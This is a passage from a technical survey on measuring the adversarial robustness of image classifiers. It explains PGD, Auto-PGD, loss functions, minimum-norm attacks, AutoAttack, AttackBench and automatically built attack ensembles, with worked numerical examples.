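The second step moves the pixels to 0.63 and 0.28, and the projection returns them to 0.60 and 0.30. The classifier now outputs "dog". In this example the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so the attack ends in the corner of the allowed set with the highest loss. In a deep network the signs change as the pixel values change, so the attack recomputes the gradient at every step.

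Together, the steps must be long enough to reach any point in the allowed set. A value that starts at one limit has to travel $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other, so 100 steps of $\varepsilon/100$ could leave it halfway. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, enough to cross the set two and a half times. But if each step is too long, the attack jumps back and forth over a peak of the loss when it gets near one.

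### Auto-PGD

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blame PGD's fixed step size for many inflated robustness results. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), requires the user to set only the total number of steps. It starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, which can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, and shortens the step when the search stops making progress.

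APGD also has momentum, meaning that each move keeps part of the previous one. It first computes the point $z^{k+1}$ that an ordinary PGD step would reach, and then moves to

$$
x^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^{k}+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^{k})+0.25\,(x^{k}-x^{k-1})\right).
$$

This damps the jumping that long steps cause.

APGD checks its progress at checkpoints that become more frequent towards the end of the run. In a run of 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised the loss to avoid a halving under this rule. APGD also halves the step size if it did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. Five halvings reduce the step size from $2\varepsilon$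 to $\varepsilon/16$.

Each time it halves the step size, the search returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because short steps explore only the area near where they begin. This return happens within a single run, whereas a random restart begins a new run from a new starting point.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 classifiers built to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. All attacks had 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. The comparison favors PGD, since an evaluator would have to try all six versions to know which was best. On most of the other classifiers, the extreme step size of $2\varepsilon$ worked best, probably because their gradients were misleading and long jumps amounted to a random search.

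On average, APGD reduced robust accuracy to 54.00%, only slightly lower than the 54.84% reached by the version of PGD that most often did best. Replacing the loss made a larger difference, with APGD's average falling to 48.53% when it used the ratio loss described below.

### Choosing the loss

Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $y$ for the true class. The logit margin loss, which Croce and Hein call the CW loss, is the highest wrong logit minus the true one:

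$$
\mathrm{Margin}=\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y .
$$

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, whereas no single value of the cross-entropy separates right answers from wrong ones when there are more than two classes. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest logit $z_{\pi_1}$ and the third-highest $z_{\pi_3}$:

$$
\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}} .
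$$

The division makes the loss independent of the logits' scale. Multiplying every logit by 100 never changes which one is highest, so the classifier gives the same answers and has the same errors. But it can stop an attack that uses cross-entropy. The gradient of that loss is

$$
\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y),
$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$. Every term contains the probability of a wrong class, so a very confident classifier has a very small gradient. For the earlier cat photograph with the logits 4, 2 and 0, scaling has these effects:

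| Logits for cat, dog, ship | Probability of dog | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.117 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 40, 20, 0 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 400, 200, 0 | $1.4\times10^{-87}$ | $1.4\times10^{-87}$ | −200 | −0.5 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient would not matter by itself. However, most networks compute in single precision, which cannot represent a positive value below about $10^{-45}$. In the last row, the computer rounds the probabilities of dog and ship to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and has no sign, so the attack stays at its random start no matter how many steps the evaluator runs.

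Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence, a ResNet-18 with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but 41.16% under APGD with a targeted form of the ratio loss. When they divided the logits by a constant, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, which confirms that the scale of the logits was the cause.

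An evaluator can therefore keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) multiplies them by a factor $c$ chosen to maximize $c(1-p)$, where $p$ is the top class's probability after scaling. With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the best factor is about 0.064, which shrinks the gap to 1.28 and raises $c(1-p)$ from $2\times10^{-9}$ to 0.014.

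Scaling the logits by a constant doesn't change the sign of the margin loss's gradient, as long as the computer can represent the scaled values. The loss is less reliable when the scale changes between queries. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a new random factor for each query, to confuse black-box attackers who compare the margin before and after a small change. A true margin of −2 might appear as −1 on one query and −6 on the next. The DLR loss would be the same both times if the attacker can see the scores of at least three classes.

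*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a margin between probabilities instead of logits, and argues that this allows more directions of attack because each probability depends on all the logits. For the same reason, the margin's gradient can vanish, as the cross-entropy's can. With logits of 400, 200 and 0, the margin is −1 and its gradient rounds to zero.

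In Croce and Hein's comparison, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single classifier and never more than 5 points better. On classifiers trained against $\ell_2$ changes, the choice of loss made little difference. Cross-entropy did best on randomised classifiers, whose output for the same image can vary. An attack using cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the image is misclassified, so the image is more likely to be misclassified again on the next random draw.

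Targeting specific wrong classes also helps. Croce and Hein ran the targeted ratio loss against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and counted an image as broken if any run made the model misclassify it. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this beat the untargeted ratio loss in 35 of 36 cases, once by 12.48 points. Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, because the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five.

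### Searching for the smallest change

PGD and APGD search for any error within a fixed $\varepsilon$, while a minimum-norm attack changes its search radius as it runs. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* introduces FMN, which alternates between adjusting the radius and taking a projected gradient step on the margin within that radius.

Before it has found an error, FMN estimates how far away the boundary between right and wrong answers is by treating the classifier as linear:

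$$
\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\|\delta\|_p+\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{\|\nabla_x(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i)\|_q},
$$

where the norm $q$ is $\ell_1$ when the budget is in $\ell_\infty$, and $\ell_2$ when it is in $\ell_2$. In the two-pixel example the original image has a logit gap of 0.5 and the gap's gradient is $(-5, 3)$, with an $\ell_1$ length of 8. The estimate is 0.5/8 = 0.0625. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by this amount does make both logits equal, at 2.8125, because this classifier really is linear. In a deep network the estimate is only a guess about where to look.

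Once FMN finds a change that causes an error, it shrinks the radius by a small percentage and tries again. If the image is then classified correctly, FMN increases the radius slightly. In the two-pixel example, a search that starts at 0.10 and shrinks the radius by 10% each time could succeed at 0.090, 0.081, 0.073 and 0.066, then fail at 0.059, after which the radius would grow again. The percentage declines over the run, so the radius settles near 0.0625. The attack keeps the smallest successful change it has found. *HO-FMN* (2024) makes the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule adjustable, and starts with an unlimited radius so that the first steps are not constrained.

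Scionis and colleagues turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack in the same way. Their APGD$_{\min}$ keeps the checkpoints and step-size halving, estimates the first radius with the linear formula, and then shrinks or expands it separately for each image. When the radius changes, the step size changes in proportion. After a halving, the search returns to the best adversarial example rather than the point with the highest loss. They ran each attack in their study for 500 steps and recorded the distance after every ten queries, so the results of shorter runs can be read from the same data.

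One minimum-norm run gives a classifier's accuracy at every budget, while PGD needs a new run for each. But minimum-norm examples lie very close to the decision boundary, so they can fail after rounding to whole brightness steps or after a new random draw in a randomised classifier. Croce and Hein therefore did not run their minimum-norm attack on three of the randomised classifiers they tested. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD usually continues past the boundary and produces a more confident error.

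### When an image counts as broken

An image is robust only if the classifier answers correctly at every point the attack visits. With $R$ runs of $T$ steps each, and $x_i^{(r,t)}$ for the version of image $i$ at step $t$ of run $r$, measured robust accuracy is

$$
\mathrm{RA}(T,R)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \min_{r\le R}\ \min_{t\le T}\ \mathbb 1\!\left[\arg\max_c f_c\big(x_i^{(r,t)}\big)=y_i\right].
$$

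Testing only the last step can miss errors, because an attack that oscillates around a peak may find an error at step 12 and lose it by step 20. The unaltered image should also be tested, as step 0, so that errors on it count too.

Keeping only the point with the highest cross-entropy can also miss a successful attack. Suppose an attack on an image of a cat visits a point where the probabilities of cat, dog and ship are 45%, 50% and 5%. The classifier predicts "dog", and the loss is 0.80. At a later point the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%, so the loss is higher, at 0.92, but the prediction is "cat" again. An evaluator who saved only the second point would record the image as robust. The margin and DLR losses avoid this problem because they are positive only for errors. With cross-entropy, the evaluator has to check the prediction at every step.

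The same rule applies to restarts. If three runs each break 40 of 100 images but together break 46, robust accuracy is 54%, not the 60% average across runs. Durgule uses three restarts and takes the worst result for each image. Once an image is broken, the evaluator can drop it from later steps and runs, which saves computation without changing the result.

Because the formula takes a minimum, adding steps or runs can't raise robust accuracy. This is guaranteed when the evaluator continues a run or adds a new run's successes to the old ones, but not when a long APGD run replaces a short one. The first checkpoint comes at step 22 in a 100-step run and at step 44 in a 200-step run, so the two runs take different paths, and the longer one may miss an error that the shorter one found.

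### Accuracy against steps

Dong and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the number of steps or queries, with the perturbation budget fixed at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. A curve that counts every step starts at clean accuracy, falls as the attack breaks more images, and eventually flattens. They recommend both these curves and curves of accuracy against the perturbation budget, because which of two classifiers appears more robust can depend on where the evaluator stops.

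Two of their attacks show how much can change. FGSM takes one step of size $\varepsilon$, and BIM takes 20 shorter steps in the manner of PGD but without a random start. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Classifier | After FGSM (1 step) | After BIM (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 without a defence | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 60.9% | 56.8% |
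| JPEG compression of the input | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| ADP, an ensemble trained to make diverse predictions | 56.0% | 12.2% |

After one step, ADP looks as robust as the network trained with PGD. After 20 steps, its accuracy is 12.2%, which is 36 points lower than the other network's and still overestimates its robustness. Croce and Hein later tested two other networks trained with the ADP method and reduced their accuracy to 1.02% and 0.00%, using a smaller perturbation budget of 0.02.

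If robust accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, the attack was too short and the final accuracy is too high. More steps of the same search are unlikely to help once accuracy has levelled off. An evaluator can check this by doubling the number of steps. If going from 100 to 200 steps causes only three more of 10,000 images to be misclassified, robust accuracy has fallen by 0.03 percentage points and has levelled off.

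An iterative attack may settle on a low peak in the loss and miss an error elsewhere. For example, suppose a single pixel can take any value from 0.40 to 0.60. The loss has a low peak at 0.46, where the classifier is still right, then falls until 0.55 and rises to a higher peak at 0.60, where the classifier is wrong. With short steps, every run that starts below 0.55 climbs to the low peak and stays there, even after ten thousand steps. Three quarters of random starts are below 0.55, so five restarts would all miss the error with a probability of 24%, and ten with a probability of 6%.

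Real networks behave similarly. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes on adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At every step size, the loss levelled off below the loss that APGD reached. A plateau is most misleading when the gradient is zero, because the loss curve is flat almost from the start. One ResNet-110 with 93.52% clean accuracy had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% under APGD with the targeted ratio loss.

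Durgule considers 20 steps enough because the loss had stopped rising by then. For a small network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, this is good evidence that the search had settled, but it doesn't rule out a higher loss elsewhere. Once the loss levels off, the evaluator should use the remaining computation to change the search, for example with new starting points, another loss function or a different attack.

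Restarts can make a large difference, as they did for the network whose claimed 52.4% fell to 7.40%. They can also add a lot of computation for little gain. The developers of another defence had reported 52.81% after 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, and in Croce and Hein's tests AutoAttack reached 52.84% with much less computation.

### Whether slow failure is a form of robustness

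Dong and colleagues consider a classifier more resistant if its accuracy falls to zero after 100 attack steps rather than 10, though they acknowledge that its worst-case accuracy is zero either way. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) applies this idea to single images, treating those that take more steps to break as less vulnerable. In its experiments on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, images at similar distances from the decision boundary needed very different numbers of steps under PGD and DeepFool. The paper concludes that distance alone does not describe an image's robustness.

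The low correlation shows that steps and distance measure different things, but not that the number of steps measures robustness, because the count depends on the attacker's settings. In the two-pixel example, with the same classifier and random start, the run reaches an error after one step if $\alpha=0.10$, two if $\alpha=0.08$ and four if $\alpha=0.025$. Croce and Hein argue that the number of steps is also a misleading measure of an attack's strength, because most of the steps may come after the loss has levelled off.

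Durgule's results give some support for using the step count as a diagnostic. He compared an ordinarily trained network with two adversarially trained ones, and recorded the step at which a single PGD run first produced a wrong answer for each of 3,000 correctly classified images. The number of steps to failure separated the networks more clearly than the rise of the loss or the steadiness of the gradient's direction, which looked similar in the two adversarially trained networks even though their robust accuracies differed substantially. But all the runs used the same step-size rule, and the networks shared one small architecture, so it is unclear whether the measure could rank different architectures. Durgule recommends it as a supplement to robust accuracy.

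Whether a classifier deserves credit for failing slowly depends largely on the threat model. Someone attacking an upload filter from outside may lose the account after 50 rejected pictures, so a classifier that takes 5,000 queries to fool is safe from that attacker. The protection disappears if the attacker obtains the weights. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a classifier that adds random noise inside the network kept 79.7% accuracy against NES, a black-box attack with up to 20,000 queries, but only 23.5% against white-box BIM. An evaluator who wants to credit slow failure should therefore include a query limit in the threat model and report accuracy at that limit. In a white-box test, the attacker can keep computing, so a misclassification at step 90 counts as much as one at step 9.

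## Combining attacks within a compute budget

Once an attack has stopped finding new errors, the evaluator can run a different one and combine the results. For example, suppose a classifier labels six images correctly, the first attack breaks images 1 and 2, and the second breaks images 3 and 4. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 67%, because four of the six images survive it. Only images 5 and 6 survive both, so the combined robust accuracy is 33%. The combined figure is the right one because a white-box attacker can try both attacks on every image and use whichever works.

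Let $r_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the classifier still labels image $x_i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For a set of attacks $\mathcal A$,

$$
\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \min_{a\in\mathcal A} r_a(x_i)}_{\text{worst case per image}}\ \le\ \underbrace{\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_a(x_i)}_{\text{lowest separate score}} .
$$

In the example, the left side is 33% and the right side is 67%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the left side, which can't be calculated from the separate scores. Two attacks that each leave 67% of images unbroken could together leave anywhere from 33% to 67%, depending on how many images both of them break. An evaluator therefore has to record which images each attack breaks as well as its score.

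The gain from combining attacks depends on how different they are. Carlini and colleagues point out that BIM and PGD are nearly identical, so running both is less useful than running one of them and a different kind of attack. They also warn that no single attack is the strongest on every classifier.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the user has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein chose attacks that tend to fail on different classifiers:

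1. APGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with the targeted ratio loss, in nine runs of 100 steps, each towards a different wrong class.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, with the same nine targets and 100 steps for each. At every step it treats the boundary between the true class and the target as flat and uses this estimate to look for a small change that crosses it.
4. Square Attack, a random search with up to 5,000 queries. It changes square blocks of the image and keeps the changes that help. It needs the classifier's scores but no gradients.

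Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of the wrong classes on ImageNet. Croce and Hein use a targeted version of FAB partly because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much compute with a thousand classes.

The four attacks run in sequence, and each receives only the images that withstood the earlier ones. An image that the first attack fools takes about 200 queries (100 forward and 100 backward passes). An image that withstands all four takes 200 queries for the first attack, 1,800 for the second and 5,000 for Square, plus those for FAB. Scionis and colleagues measured averages per image ranging from under 200 queries for networks that lost all their accuracy to 7,566 for one that kept 77.1%.

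On many classifiers the last two attacks, FAB and Square, break almost no additional images. The CIFAR-10 network with a claimed robust accuracy of 62.5% classifies 8,969 of the 10,000 test images correctly before any attack. After the first attack 6,174 are still classified correctly, and after the second 5,953 or 5,954. The final count is 5,953, so FAB and Square together broke at most one more image, although Square alone used about 30 million forward passes. The first row of the next table shows this network, and the other rows show cases where the extra attacks mattered more. All figures in the table are robust accuracies in percent.

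| Dataset and norm | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 94.61 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 |
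| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 73.27 | 74.70 | 72.91 | 73.18 | 83.10 | 72.91 |

In the second row, FAB and targeted APGD have almost the same score but succeed on partly different images, so the score for all four attacks together is 2.17 points below that of the best single attack. In the third row, FAB finds no adversarial examples, since its score of 79.28% equals the network's clean accuracy, while Square does better than every gradient-based attack. Square was also the strongest of the four on most of the MNIST classifiers. Targeted APGD was usually the strongest on the other datasets, and its score was never more than 12 points above the best single attack's. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

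In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-evaluate more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic classifiers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published. About half of these differences were smaller than 4 points, but 13 exceeded 10 points, and 8 of those exceeded 30. In all nine tests on classifiers with random components, the result was also lower than the published one, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

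Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks from their developers' code. These differences might explain a correction of a point or two, but not one of 30 points. The larger corrections also changed the ranking. The network with a claimed accuracy of 66.9% under attack fell to 26.93%, well below an early network trained with ordinary adversarial training, which fell only from a claimed 47.04% to 44.04%.

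### AttackBench and the optimality index

AutoAttack's designers chose its component attacks by judgement. Choosing them by measurement first requires a fair comparison, which is difficult because the papers that introduce new attacks use different classifiers, software and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2025) tested 20 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions, using 102 implementations from six software libraries and the attacks' original code.

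AttackBench wraps each classifier in a counter that records every forward and backward pass. It stops an attack after 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A limit on steps would be less fair, because some attacks use several queries per step. The wrapper returns the smallest successful change found, whereas many implementations return only the last one. For fixed-budget attacks such as APGD, the queries used in repeated searches at different values of $\varepsilon$ count towards the 2,000.

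The result for each attack is a robustness curve $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$. A stronger attack finds errors at smaller distances, so its curve falls sooner and encloses less area. The area under the robustness evaluation curve (AUREC) is

$$
\mathrm{AUREC}_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .
$$

AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and uses these distances to draw a combined curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. The upper limit $\varepsilon_0$ is the perturbation budget at which this curve reaches zero. An image counts as correct until the budget reaches its distance, so the area under a curve up to $\varepsilon_0$ equals the average distance found, with distances above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$.

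Areas from different classifiers aren't directly comparable, because a more robust classifier has a larger area under any attack. The optimality index therefore compares each attack with the combined curve, whose area is $\mathrm{AUREC}_\star$:

$$
\mathrm{AOI}_a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\mathrm{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\mathrm{AUREC}_\star},
$$

where $\rho(0)$ is clean accuracy. The index is 1 for an attack that always matches the best distance and 0 for one that finds no errors within $\varepsilon_0$. AttackBench ranks attacks by their average index over several classifiers.

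The five images from earlier have smallest known distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 steps, which average 6. Clean accuracy is 0.8 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 14, so their product is 11.2. If an attack finds a distance of 9 instead of 5 for the third image, its average is 6.8 and its index is (11.2 − 6.8) / (11.2 − 6), or 85%.

The index depends heavily on the hardest image, which alone sets $\varepsilon_0$. If the last distance were 44 instead of 14 and the attack found it correctly, the same mistake on the third image would lower the index only to 97%. Two attacks with indices of 98% and 99% may therefore differ noticeably at the budgets that matter to the evaluator.

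On five CIFAR-10 classifiers, a different attack had the best average index in each norm: 98.4% in $\ell_0$, 93.2% in $\ell_1$, 92.9% in $\ell_2$ and 97.6% in $\ell_\infty$. Because no attack reached 100% in any norm, Cinà and colleagues see a reason to combine attacks. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

In AttackBench, scores could differ more between versions of the same attack than between different attacks. APGD scored 90.9% in $\ell_1$ with its original code but about 26% with the version in the ART library. By default, ART starts each search from five random points instead of one, so it used up its queries before trying smaller perturbation budgets. The low score partly reflects AttackBench's query limit, and ART's version might do well with more queries. But an evaluator with a similar limit would greatly overestimate the model's robustness and see no sign of a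 problem.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors in the attack software and describe three of them. The original code of one attack crashes unless every image is misclassified at the start. One implementation of DeepFool fails on certain labels, and an implementation of the $\ell_0$ version of FMN fails when it projects an image back into the allowed set. Crashes like these are less dangerous than the ART result because the evaluator notices them.

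### Constructing an ensemble automatically

A ranking of single attacks isn't enough to build a good ensemble, because the second-best attack may break the same images as the best. Suppose three attacks run on the six images from the start of the section:

| Attack | Steps | Images broken |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Q | 50 | 1, 2, 3 |
| R | 40 | 5 |

Q is the second-best attack but adds nothing to P, while R, the weakest, adds image 5. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, describe a procedure called AutoAE that takes this overlap into account. It starts with an empty ensemble $E$ and repeatedly adds the attack $a$ with the number of steps $t$ that gives the largest gain per step:

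$$
\frac{S(E+(a,t))-S(E)}{t},
$$

where $S$ is the share of images that at least one attack in the ensemble breaks. In the example, AutoAE would choose Q first, since it breaks three images in 50 steps. R would come next, with one new image in 40 steps, and P last, because it now adds only image 4 and takes 100 steps. AutoAE stops when no attack breaks another image or when the next addition would exceed the limit on steps.

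Liu and colleagues prove that this ensemble reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest success rate possible for any ensemble of the candidates with the same number of steps. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that adding an attack to an ensemble never breaks more new images than adding it to a subset of that ensemble. The guarantee is loose. If the best ensemble broke half of the images, this one would be guaranteed to break only 32%. The guarantee also applies only to the classifier and images used to construct the ensemble.

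For other classifiers, the evidence is experimental. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for $\ell_\infty$ and one for $\ell_2$, each using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a single adversarially trained network and a limit of 1,000 steps. The two networks ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. Liu and colleagues then tested the ensembles, unchanged, on 45 of the strongest classifiers on RobustBench. For 44 of these classifiers, the ensembles' result was at least as low as those of both AutoAttack and CAA, an automatic method that chains attacks so that each starts where the last ended. For the remaining classifier, CAA's result was 0.02 points lower. For 29 of the 45, the ensembles' result was lower than any previously known.

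Most of the new records on the CIFAR datasets improve on the old ones by less than 0.1 points, or fewer than ten test images. On ImageNet, the improvements range from 0.18 to 1.44 points. In one CIFAR-10 outlier, a network's robust accuracy under $\ell_2$ fell from 67.68% to 64.40%, while no other $\ell_2$ result in the test improved by more than 0.04 points.

Liu and colleagues reported an even larger drop from an ensemble they built specifically for the top classifier in $\ell_\infty$. It lowered that network's accuracy to 46.3%, from 66.53% under their general ensemble. They see this as a sign of how much a specially built ensemble can achieve. However, both ensembles draw on the same candidate attacks, so a different choice among them would have had to break another 2,000 images. Both outliers need independent confirmation, which would be easy with the altered images because anyone can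 check whether each one is within the budget and misclassified.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the candidate attacks and on the network used to construct the combination. If the candidates are too similar, combining them achieves little. If the network is so weak that every attack breaks it, the method cannot distinguish good attacks from poor ones.

### Allocating queries across whole curves

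AutoAE optimises an ensemble for one budget $\varepsilon$ and one classifier. Scionis and colleagues use a similar greedy procedure for minimum-norm attacks, but they measure improvement by the optimality index of the ensemble, averaged over many classifiers. If $\mathbf q$ lists the queries given to each attack, then raising attack $a$ from $q_a$ to $\hat q$ queries has the score

$$
g_{a,\hat q}=\frac{\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\mathbf q')-\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\mathbf q)}{\hat q-q_a},
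$$

where $\mathbf q'$ is the list after the change. The procedure makes the change with the highest score and repeats this until the total budget runs out or no change helps. It can therefore extend an attack that it chose earlier as well as add a new one.

The pool has seven attacks, including FMN and APGD$_{\min}$, the minimum-norm version of APGD. Each attack can run without a target or towards any of nine wrong classes, and five of the seven can also start from five further random points. Scionis and colleagues saved the distances found during each run of 1,000 queries, so they could calculate the result of any allocation without running the attacks again. However, collecting these distances in $\ell_\infty$ would take about 60,000 queries per image for four attack versions with fifteen runs each.

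They used 17 of their 30 classifiers (12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet) to construct the ensembles and held out the other 13 (8 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet) for testing. For each norm, they recorded the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. These tiers are nested, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend the same run later.

The allocations are uneven. The 4,000-query ensemble for $\ell_\infty$ gives 2,400 queries to APGD$_{\min}$ with the ratio loss, mostly for restarts, and 800 each to FMN and to APGD$_{\min}$ with cross-entropy. For $\ell_1$, the first run of FMN gets only 100 queries even in the largest tier, because running it longer rarely improved on what the other attacks had found.

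On the held-out classifiers, the average index differed from the training average by less than 0.4 points in every norm and tier, so the ensembles did not merely suit the networks they were built on. The comparison with AutoAttack at 12,000 queries depends on the measure:

| Norm | Held-out classifiers with an index at least as high as under AutoAttack | Held-out classifiers with accuracy at least as low at the standard budget | Average advantage in accuracy |
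|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The first column favours the new ensembles, which the procedure built to approximate whole curves. AutoAttack measures one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever AutoAttack's true curve falls below these lines, its index is too low. This may matter in $\ell_\infty$, where the average indices are close, at 99.57% for the new ensemble and 99.23% for AutoAttack.

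AutoAttack uses all its queries at the perturbation budget being tested. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, it gave slightly lower accuracies on average than the 12,000-query ensemble, and it never needed more than 6,691 queries per image on the held-out networks. AutoAttack is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who wants only the usual $\ell_\infty$ figure, but the new ensemble is better for one who wants the whole curve.

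The large gain in $\ell_2$ comes from classifiers trained against a different norm. Of the 22 networks in the full set that were trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 21 had lower $\ell_2$ accuracy under the new ensemble than under AutoAttack, by up to 4.8 points, and the other was already at zero under AutoAttack. On the four networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, the two methods' results differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack's figures are thus probably tighter for the threat model a classifier was trained for than for others. An evaluator who tests an $\ell_\infty$-trained classifier in $\ell_2$ should add other attacks.

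### What a cheap run can decide

Extra queries can only lower the measured curve, so a short run can show that a classifier fails a requirement but not that it meets one.

At an $\ell_1$ budget of 40, one held-out ImageNet network had an accuracy of 38.2% after 4,000 queries, 36.6% after 8,000 and 35.7% after 12,000. A buyer who requires 40% can reject it after 4,000 queries, but one who requires 37% would wrongly accept it at that point and discover the mistake only by continuing to 8,000. Even the full 12,000 queries could not confirm that the network meets a requirement of 35%, since a better attack might lower its accuracy further.

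Scionis and colleagues used the same reasoning to compare two classifiers. They tested C6, the best of their CIFAR-10 networks in $\ell_\infty$, with 12,000 queries and C9 with 4,000. C9's curve was already below C6's at every perturbation budget, and at 8/255 C9 scored 36.0% and C6 66.7%. More queries on C9 could only widen the gap, so they rejected it after a third of the usual number of queries.

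Their argument is sound as long as C6's measured curve stays where it is. But that curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it. A 30-point gap between two ordinarily tested networks is unlikely to disappear this way, but a one-point gap might. To rule out a reversal completely, the evaluator would need a certified lower bound for C6 that lies above C9's measured curve.

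### A fixed ensemble or an adjustable one

A fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack prevents developers from making their classifier look better by picking a weak attack or too few steps, and it keeps results from 2020 comparable with new ones. But developers can design against a fixed ensemble, and a classifier may score well because it happens to resist those four attacks in particular, as the MeanSparse network did. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

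An adjustable ensemble can cover $\ell_0$, include new attacks and use as many queries as the compute budget allows. But two evaluators who choose different pools or tiers may publish different accuracies for the same network. Scionis and colleagues reduce this problem by publishing a fixed reference pool and three fixed tiers. Evaluators should report the ensemble's version and tier, and use the same version and tier for every classifier they compare.

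The word "optimality" can mislead, because the index compares an attack only with the best results in the pool. In the five-image example, an attack that found distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 would have an index of 100%. Adding another attack that reached the third image at a distance of 3 would lower the first attack's index to 93%, although its results hadn't changed. An index of 99.6% therefore does not mean that the measured curve is within 0.4% of the true curve.

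The danger is greatest when all attacks in the pool share a weakness. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that their pool does not faithfully evaluate classifiers with misleading gradients. The error can be large. For the third network in the AutoAttack table, the best result from a single gradient-based attack was 32.34%, and that attack would look nearly optimal in a pool of similar ones. Square, which uses no gradients, lowered the figure to 20.44%.

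## Checking that a failed attack means a robust model

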